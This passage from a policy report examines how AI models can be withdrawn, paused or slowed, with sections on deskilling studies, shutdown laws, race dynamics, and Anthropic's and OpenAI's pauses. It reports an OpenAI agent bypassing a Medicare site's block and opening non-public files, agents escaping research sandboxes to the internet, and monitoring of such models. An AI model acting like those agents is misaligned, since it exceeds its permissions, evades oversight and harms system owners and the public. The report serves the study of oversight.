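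The following year, a team at Microsoft published the model WizardLM-2 on 15 April and took it down within about a day. The team said it had accidentally skipped a required toxicity test, which checks whether a model produces abusive or hateful text. People had already downloaded the weights and soon put copies back online. Microsoft could do little legally to stop them, since it had released at least some of the weights under the Apache 2.0 licence, which gives permanent and irrevocable permission to copy.

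Microsoft noticed and acted on its mistake faster than OpenAI did with the flattering update, but its speed made almost no difference. The consequences were slight in both the Meta and Microsoft cases because the models were weak by today's standards. The same events would be far more serious with a model that could break into well-protected systems.

### Skills that people may lose

A hosted model can also become hard to withdraw because its users get worse at doing the work without it. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI software can mark suspicious growths on the screen as the camera passes.

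Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced AI software for colonoscopy at the end of 2021. After that, the same doctors worked with the software on some days and without it on others. The study compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the software arrived with those done without it in the three months after. The 19 doctors averaged 27.6 years in medicine and had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

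Before the AI software arrived, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 percent of patients (226 of 795). Afterwards, when working without it, they found one in 22.4 percent (145 of 648), a fall of 6 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). With the software on, the rate was 25.3 percent, higher than their unaided rate in the same months but lower than their rate before it arrived.

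The software may not have caused all of the fall. Patients were not randomly assigned to the two periods, and different patients came in each. Poland suspended its national screening programme at the start of 2022, so the centres could take more people from their waiting lists. They did 795 colonoscopies in the first period and 1,382 in the second, and busier doctors may look less carefully. The centres with the highest rates at the start also fell the most, which chance alone tends to produce. A literature search for the 2026 review *Augmentation or erosion?* found no other direct evidence of doctors losing skills to AI.

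A Norwegian trial comes closer to testing a withdrawal, because the researchers took the software away and measured what happened next. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies in three phases and recorded how often they found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

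| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| 7 less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group changed significantly between the first phase and the last. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss of skill may be temporary, because the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days when the researchers measured their unaided work. For experienced Norwegian doctors, the odds of finding a polyp after the software was removed were between 0.76 and 1.12 times the odds before it was introduced. The Polish estimate was 0.69, so a lasting loss that large looks unlikely in Norway.

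The trial also has limitations. Doctors judged the size of polyps by eye, whereas the Polish study counted growths that a laboratory had identified. Three of the less experienced doctors did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase. An average over a whole phase can also hide poor performance in the first two weeks, the period that matters most if a hospital suddenly loses its software. All the doctors in both studies had learned the job without AI, so neither study can show how doctors who trained with it from the first day, and have no earlier skill to return to, would manage without it.

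### What switching off leaves behind

Even a prompt shutdown does not undo what a model has already done. In June 2026, during an internal test, OpenAI had an agent research public spending on medicine. The website for statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance, blocked some of its requests. On 18 June the agent bypassed the restriction, opened files that were not public, and wrote files to an internal server, according to TechRadar's *This situation is obviously unacceptable* (2026).

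OpenAI found the breach on 11 August, 54 days later, while reviewing its models' earlier activity after the Hugging Face attack. It told the Australian government 30 days after that, by email to a public inbox for reports of security flaws. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), a summary of press reports, officials read the email on 11 September, passed it to the country's cyber intelligence agency on 15 September and first asked OpenAI for details on 22 September.

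By then there was probably nothing left to switch off, because the test had been in June. The remaining work was to find out what the agent had read and written and which other systems it had entered. Three other agencies may also have been affected. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said there was no evidence of a wider compromise, and that OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent opened patient records. The reliability of both statements depends on how good each side's records were. The government's systems had not detected the breach at the time, and Albanese wanted investigators to find out why.

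Officials can delete the files the agent wrote, but they can't be sure of removing every copy of what it read, because OpenAI's logs of the test may hold some. The harm was small because the site held statistics. If the agent had reached individual medical records, patients would have gone 84 days without knowing they needed to protect themselves.

### Who can order a withdrawal

Developers made all of these decisions themselves. In the European Union, Article 93 of the AI Act lets the European Commission request that the developer of a general-purpose model reduce a risk, restrict access to the model, withdraw it or recall it. The Commission may first hold talks in which the developer can offer binding commitments, and it can fine a developer that refuses a request. National authorities have similar powers over finished AI products and can set a deadline of at most 15 working days.

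The EU AI Act distinguishes withdrawing an AI system from recalling it. Withdrawing a system means stopping its further supply, while recalling it means getting it back, taking it out of service or disabling it for people who already have it. Microsoft withdrew WizardLM-2 but could not recall it. The European Commission could order the publisher of an open-weight model to do both, but the publisher would only be able to withdraw it.

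In Britain, members of both houses of Parliament proposed a power to shut AI down in an emergency. Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat, proposed an amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, calling it a necessary "kill switch". A version by the Labour MP, *Alex Sobel's amendment*, would let a minister order the shutdown of data centres, or of AI systems running in them, during an "AI security or operational emergency".

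The British government rejected a call for an AI "kill switch" on 11 September 2026. A spokesperson said Britain "cannot simply turn AI off" and that blocking models there would not stop people developing or misusing them elsewhere, according to LBC's *UK Government rejects call for ‘kill switch’* (2026). Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, agreed that a switch in one country would do little against superintelligent systems built in the United States. TechRadar's *You're still going to be steamrolled by the super intelligences* reports that he was more hopeful about companies working together.

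The government's argument holds for a model running abroad. An Australian switch would not have stopped OpenAI's agent unless the agent was running in Australia. But the argument does not rebut Sobel's narrower proposal, which covers only machines in Britain. The existence of copies elsewhere would be a poor reason to leave a dangerous system running in a British data centre. A shutdown power could also do harm, since a minister who used it too readily would cut off hospitals and businesses along with the faulty system.

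In October the government proposed a different clause. *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026) reports that it would give ministers broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems. These powers could help officials notice a fault earlier. New pledges from the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, did not go as far. Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body, objected that the pledges had no timetable and placed no obligation on developers, according to ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*.

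An American bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, would require companies to keep the ability to stop their most powerful systems. The Department of Homeland Security could order a slowdown or shutdown, with penalties of up to $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. The bill's sponsors introduced it two days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face attack, and it was still in committee in late November. As Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out, the bill covers only systems offered to outside customers and excludes incidents during structured testing. It would therefore not cover the attack that prompted it, and probably not the Medicare breach.

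### Signs that a rollback would fail

A developer that promises to withdraw a model if something goes wrong is making a claim that outsiders can check beforehand.

It is a bad sign if a developer has never rehearsed withdrawing a model. OpenAI needed a day to restore a version that it had replaced less than a week earlier. A developer that retired its previous model months ago and reassigned the computers that ran it will need longer, and without a rehearsal it can only guess how much longer. A developer should be able to say when it last held a full rehearsal and how many hours that took.

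A fault can also be hard to detect because it improves the measure that would have to reveal it. Flattery raises satisfaction scores, and an agent that breaks rules to complete tasks raises the count of completed tasks, so neither measure can reveal the problem. The developer needs at least one check that doesn't rely on the signals used in training, and someone whose doubts can stop a release even when the numbers look good.

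American nuclear reactor operators work under written limits and must shut down the reactor when they cross one. If an AI company has no such limits for withdrawing a model, managers will have to decide quickly, under pressure from customers and competitors, and they will be tempted to wait for more evidence.

A hospital or company can test its dependence on a model by working without it for a day, as the Norwegian doctors did for months, and seeing what fails. Gary Barlet of the security firm Illumio warns in ITPro's *Preparing for an AI 'kill switch'* that a sudden shutdown could disrupt work overnight. If customers have no other supplier and have never practised working without the model, they will press the developer to turn it back on, and may have good reason to.

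The developer of AI agents should be able to list what each agent did last week and which passwords and keys it holds, and to cancel those keys one at a time. An executive at the software company ThoughtSpot argues in TechRadar's *Why kill switches won’t contain AI incidents* that these controls would help more than an emergency shutdown power. They would not have prevented the Medicare breach, in which the agent needed no password, but good records could have shortened the 54 days OpenAI took to find the breach.

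Finally, the developer needs to check where the weights are. Cloud providers, business partners and customers with their own servers may hold copies. The developer can switch off the copies on its own machines. To withdraw the others, it needs a contract, a technical method of disabling them, and some evidence that the method works when the other party does not cooperate.

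## Holding back when rivals may go ahead

Even a developer that can track down every copy of its own model cannot control what other developers release. In a race, holding back may only let a less careful developer take the lead. If many developers could release the same technology, the most optimistic one decides for everyone whether it is released.

### When stopping helps a careless rival

Suppose that whoever first builds a very powerful AI system largely decides how safe the outcome is. A careful company's system would carry a 10 percent chance of catastrophe, or 4 percent if the company spent another six months on safety. Its rival's system would carry 20 percent, and the rival has a 30 percent chance of finishing first. If nobody delays, the total risk is

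0.7 × 10% + 0.3 × 20% = 13%.

If the careful company delays, its own system becomes safer but the rival is more likely to win. If the rival's chance of finishing first rises to 40 percent, the total risk falls to 10.4 percent and the delay is worthwhile. If it rises to 70 percent, the total risk rises to 15.2 percent and the delay makes things worse. The break-even point is about 56 percent. Whether "if we stop, someone worse will get there first" is a good argument therefore depends on how close the rival is and how much the extra six months would improve safety.

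If both companies take the six months, and the rival's risk falls in the same proportion to 8 percent, the total risk is 5.2 percent. If only the careful company waits, the total would be 8.8 percent even if its delay did not help the rival.

The argument for pressing on also assumes that the company making it is the careful one. Managers at the rival may believe the same about their own company, in which case both press on. Joe Benton, a former Anthropic researcher, wrote that many safety researchers feel their companies are "trapped in a race", according to the Associated Press's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Says AI Industry Needs to Slow Down* (2026). They expect that if they stopped, less conscientious people would take their place.

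### When the most optimistic decides

In 1859 Thomas Austin, an Australian farmer, imported a dozen or two rabbits from England to hunt. Many other people could have done this and had not. The rabbits became one of the country's worst pests. *The Unilateralist's Curse* (Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas, 2013) uses the case to illustrate a problem that arises even when nobody is selfish or reckless.

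Suppose that a release would do more harm than good, and that n developers could each make it. All of them want what is best for everyone, but each has a chance p of wrongly judging the release to be a good idea. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one goes ahead is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If ten developers each have an independent 10 percent chance of publishing by mistake, the chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65 percent. The other nine cannot prevent this by holding back. The problem is worst for actions that nobody can undo, such as publishing a model's weights.

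If the ten developers voted and followed the majority, the chance of a wrong release would fall to about 1 in 7,000. Both figures hold only if the developers' mistakes are independent. If all ten shared the same blind spot and always judged alike, the chance would be 10 percent with or without a vote.

Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity", under which people who could each take the same step should be less willing to act alone. They could share their evidence, vote, or obey an existing law. Someone who cannot consult the others can ask what it would mean if everyone else had considered the step and rejected it. In one of their examples, four people are able to act, and each should go ahead only if the benefit looks larger than the typical error in their own estimate.

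Bostrom and colleagues admit that the historical record is awkward for this principle. Under it, Galileo would have had to keep quiet about the Earth's motion, and Daniel Ellsberg could not have leaked the Pentagon Papers, the secret US history of the Vietnam War. They answer that people may remember successful unilateral acts better than failed ones, and that scholars in Galileo's day were too deferential to begin with. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, an online reply to the paper, builds on their admission. Reversibility also matters, since other astronomers could check Galileo's claims and reject them if he was wrong, but Australians could not undo the release of rabbits.

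National laws solve only part of the problem, because the country most in favor of a project will allow it. Conversely, if a treaty needs every country's signature, the most reluctant country can block it, however good it is for the rest.

The biologists who paused recombinant DNA work in 1974 largely avoided the problem of rivals going ahead, because few laboratories could do the experiments. But the number of organisations that can build a given AI model grows every year.

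### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

In its first Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, Anthropic promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of danger, as GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains. The company dropped that promise on 24 February 2026. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and Anthropic writes that it "cannot commit" to following those industry-wide recommendations unilaterally. It argues that if one developer paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. It adds that this situation had not yet arisen.

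In a post published the same day, Anthropic (2026) also gave practical reasons. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. But the tests did not show that the risk was high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were ambiguous. Such studies take so long that more powerful models exist by the time they finish. Anthropic also thought that no company could protect its model weights against the most capable governments without help from the state.

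The policy still commits Anthropic to delay if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a comparable model, or if it has strong evidence that every such competitor is handling the risks well and Anthropic needs time to match them. Neither condition covers the most likely situation, in which rivals are close behind and nobody knows how safe their models are. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz welcomed the company's honesty because he thought it better to withdraw a promise openly than to break it just before a release. But he thought Anthropic now relied on arguments that only Anthropic itself had to find reasonable.

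### OpenAI's two pauses

OpenAI paused some of its training twice in 2026. It announced the first pause on 18 August, after the Hugging Face attack and early signs that GPT-6 Astra might reach its "Critical" level in cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for good results, on the latest models it meant to deploy. Its largest planned run stayed on hold longer. Smaller training runs and product work continued, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026).

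OpenAI used the time to isolate its test environments and extend its monitoring. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that the monitoring adds about 20 percent to the computing power used by the activity it covers. If staff cannot show within 30 minutes that a serious alarm is false, they are supposed to pause the activity.

The second pause came in September, after a research model used a configuration error to reach the internet. It lasted 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. OpenAI had teams of agents try to escape from its research environments, and they reached the live internet after finding unknown software flaws and moving between systems. The company fixed what they had found and resumed training on 1 October.

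This is good evidence that a short pause can be useful, but outsiders have to take most of it on trust. Liu (2026), reporting on the August pause for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, quotes users who asked how outsiders could tell a safety pause from an excuse for a disappointing training run. METR and Redwood Research, which independently found weaknesses in OpenAI's monitoring, had not checked the company's repairs when they published, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). The two pauses lasted less than four weeks in total, and OpenAI still released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, so they are weak evidence about whether a company could sustain a six-month pause.

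### "We Must Pace the Frontier"

In January 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, still thought slowing AI was impossible because autocracies would carry on regardless, according to *Dario Amodei appelle à ralentir le développement de l'IA* (Puel, 2026). On 12 September he called for a slowdown. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gives two reasons for his change of mind. AI had begun to speed up the development of its own successors (recursive self-improvement), and the Hugging Face attack had shown what a group of misaligned agents would do. He feared that within 6 to 12 months such a group could take over much of the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

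Amodei proposed that:

1. every leading AI company give outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, which Anthropic promised to do at once;
2. companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the speed of development, with help from governments;
3. democratic governments seek an agreement with authoritarian ones, above all China.

He argued that spending an extra year or two on alignment before AI reaches critical abilities could greatly reduce the danger, but he did not want to halt training. In 2023, when Elon Musk and others signed an open letter asking for a six-month pause, Amodei did not sign. He now says the models of that time were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers, and compares studying them to using experiments on bacteria to learn about human psychology.

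Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed the same day and promised to admit evaluators too. Musk wrote "Dario is right", according to Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started*. The magazine's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that he later said research was unlikely to slow but companies could withhold new abilities from the public. Withholding them would not have prevented the Hugging Face attack, which came from models under internal testing.

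Governments were less receptive. President Trump rejected a slowdown because "whoever wins AI wins", and China's state-run Global Times called the proposal an attempt to hold back Chinese AI, according to Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. The White House has since set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents and issued an accord that encourages companies to admit evaluators.

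Anthropic drew the harshest criticism. On 18 November the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, published a statement calling the company "not a safe AI company". The signatories, more than 1,000 within a week, objected that Anthropic warns against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organisers also cited the promise Anthropic had dropped in February.

Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (30 November 2026) proposed principles for a law and listed the steps Anthropic was taking in the meantime. The company had put off the main training of its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, and paused the general release of new frontier models until it could detect misuse better. It also barred any new model that advances the frontier from helping to build later ones for 14 days, except in safety research. According to Freedom Bunker's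 *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), Amodei said no incident had prompted the training delay. He also called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Google had released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November.

Amodei defends staying near the front with the idea of a "race to the top", in which a leading company's good practices attract the best recruits and competitors copy them. Mowshowitz replies in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026) that a leader also draws its competitors into a faster race towards superintelligence. Amodei concedes that being ahead speeds up the field and that a company in second place can still have some influence by good example, which weakens the case for needing to lead.

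### Less time to learn

On 5 November METR published an estimate, based on Anthropic's internal data, that the company's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR thought most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help others speed up, so outsiders cannot fully check the estimate.

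If the estimate is right, a year-long study now ends after the models have made what used to be two years of progress. AI can speed up some kinds of learning, such as searching software for flaws, but it does much less for a laboratory trial, a new law, or a school's effort to learn over several terms how its pupils have changed. Anthropic's biology trial had this problem even before the estimate. Halving the pace of development would only return it to its 2024 and 2025 level, which hardly anyone thought slow at the time.

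The estimate also shows how large a slowdown Amodei is asking for. If a critical ability is a year away at the present speed, gaining one extra year means developing at half that speed throughout, and gaining two means developing at a third of it. A six-week delay is much smaller. METR's figure covers only one company and only tasks with a clear measure of success, so AI progress overall may have sped up by less.

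### The case against slowing down

Competition with China is the most common objection. Amodei says the American lead over Chinese models is generally 6 to 12 months at most. A six-week delay would use up between a tenth and a quarter of that, but the extra year or two he wants is longer than the whole lead. So the United States could not slow down alone for that long without falling behind. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that Amodei wants to lengthen the lead by keeping advanced chips and chipmaking equipment out of China, and by preventing the theft of models and their unauthorised distillation (training a model on a stronger model's answers). These measures might work, but they give Chinese officials a reason to see the proposal as the Global Times did, and he needs their cooperation for his third step.

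Open-weight models raise a similar difficulty. The best are only some months behind the leading hosted models, so somebody else may soon permanently release what a cautious company withholds. But followers learn partly by copying the leaders, so a slower leader should slow them a little too. Defenders can use the extra months to repair their systems before the ability spreads. Slowing the leading companies can therefore delay the problem, but it doesn't solve it.

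Delay also leads to deaths if it postpones cures. Amodei writes that his father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later. If a technology could end all death, delaying it by six weeks would lead to about seven million deaths, at about 170,000 a day. The number of deaths caused by delaying one model by six weeks must be far smaller, because medical researchers can keep using existing models and new drugs still need years of trials. But it is above zero and grows with the length of the delay.

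Others suspect that the companies will write rules to suit themselves. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of an AI video company, argues that rules only the largest laboratories can afford to follow would shut out newcomers, and that Amodei says nothing about who would restrain the regulator. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) objects for nearly the opposite reason. He doubts that the industry should police itself and points out that Anthropic is winning the race it wants to slow. Amodei answers that the law should apply only to the leading companies, leave states free to go further, and keep companies liable for the harm they cause.

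Anthropic's record counts against it here. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI says the only federal bill the company has supported was an industry draft in October. It would have overridden some state laws and limited the government's power to block dangerous models, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026). As a fair test, Bullock suggests writing the strong bill Amodei describes and seeing whether Anthropic supports it.

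Finally, a delay is wasted if nobody uses it well. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that Anthropic has moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security, plans to add more than 100, and has fixed over 18,000 internal security problems. These figures measure effort but do not show how much safer the next model will be. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, argue that neither scientists nor regulators can yet reliably tell which models will be dangerous. In their view, case-by-case approval would let companies continue as before "but now with a stamp of approval". If they are right, the best use of any delay is to develop better tests, and developers should not resume just because a set number of days has passed.

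### What each proposal would need

The proposals differ most in whose agreement they require and in what someone would have to check.

| Proposal | Who has to agree | What someone has to check | Progress by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators inside each company | The company, unless a law requires it | Whether the company keeps its own rules | Under way at Anthropic and OpenAI |
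| Agreement among companies to slow down | The companies and the US government | Whether each company slows its internal work too | Amodei has asked for legal waivers |
| Wait of 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps build the next | Congress | What companies use their models for internally | Anthropic waits 14 days voluntarily |
| Block on models whose abilities outrun their safeguards | Congress and an expert agency | Abilities and safeguards, both hard to measure | No thresholds proposed |
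| Agreement with China | Both governments | Training in another country's data centres | Hotline for incidents |
| Ban on superintelligence | Congress, and other countries for it to work | Whether a planned system would cross the line | Bill introduced in September |

Embedding outside evaluators in AI companies requires the fewest parties to agree, and the other proposals depend on something similar. In October, Anthropic gave six METR employees this kind of access. Anthropic can require narrow redactions to their reports but cannot veto them. In November, OpenAI announced agreements with four outside organisations. Evaluators can reveal that a company has broken a promise but cannot force it to comply, and a company that lets them in voluntarily can presumably also remove them.

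Antitrust law generally forbids competitors to agree to limit what they sell, and a pact to delay new models could violate it even if the motive is safety. Amodei therefore wants the government to issue waivers. Bostrom and colleagues had already pointed out that helping a powerful group cooperate is good only if its aims are good. Society is better off, for example, when the members of a criminal cartel cannot trust one another. A public agency that sets the pace would avoid this problem, but it would need a law giving it that power.

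The 60-day waiting period is easier to define than a threshold for dangerous abilities, but someone still has to decide which models are much stronger than their predecessors and verify that engineers are not using them early. Andrew Yoon of CivAI, a safety nonprofit, considers the wait too short and says that nothing in Amodei's plan would stop progress from speeding up dramatically. A bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would go much further, permanently banning superintelligence and pausing advanced AI development until federal rules are in place.

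China is the hardest country to reach an agreement with. Amodei would accept one only if it had "ironclad verifiability" or was so limited that cheating would not be militarily decisive, according to The Indian Express. Nuclear inspectors can look for enriched uranium, and the nearest equivalent for AI is advanced chips. Large data centres are hard to hide, but counting their chips shows only how much computing power a country has, not whether it is training a new model or answering customers' questions. A limited agreement, such as one to share warnings about incidents, needs much less inspection, which may be why the hotline came first. Governments could also follow the Montreal Protocol's example and restrict trade in chips with countries that refuse to join an agreement.

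### What the public wants

Polls suggest that most Americans would accept slower AI development. Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank concerned with American competitiveness, surveyed more than 3,000 adults in spring 2025. Eighty percent wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if that slowed development, while 9 percent preferred the fastest possible development with fewer rules. In a poll of 2,000 American adults that the Future of Life Institute published that October, 64 percent thought that nobody should develop superhuman AI until it is proven safe and controllable, or ever. Only 5 percent supported fast, lightly regulated development. The institute has a stake in the answer because it organised the 2023 letter asking for a pause, but the Gallup survey also found that most people favoured caution.

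Both polls are more than a year old and predate the Hugging Face attack, which may have made people more cautious. Neither question covered how long a delay people would accept, or whether they would still want one if China did not slow down. Most people in the Gallup survey also thought it important for the United States to have more advanced AI than other countries.
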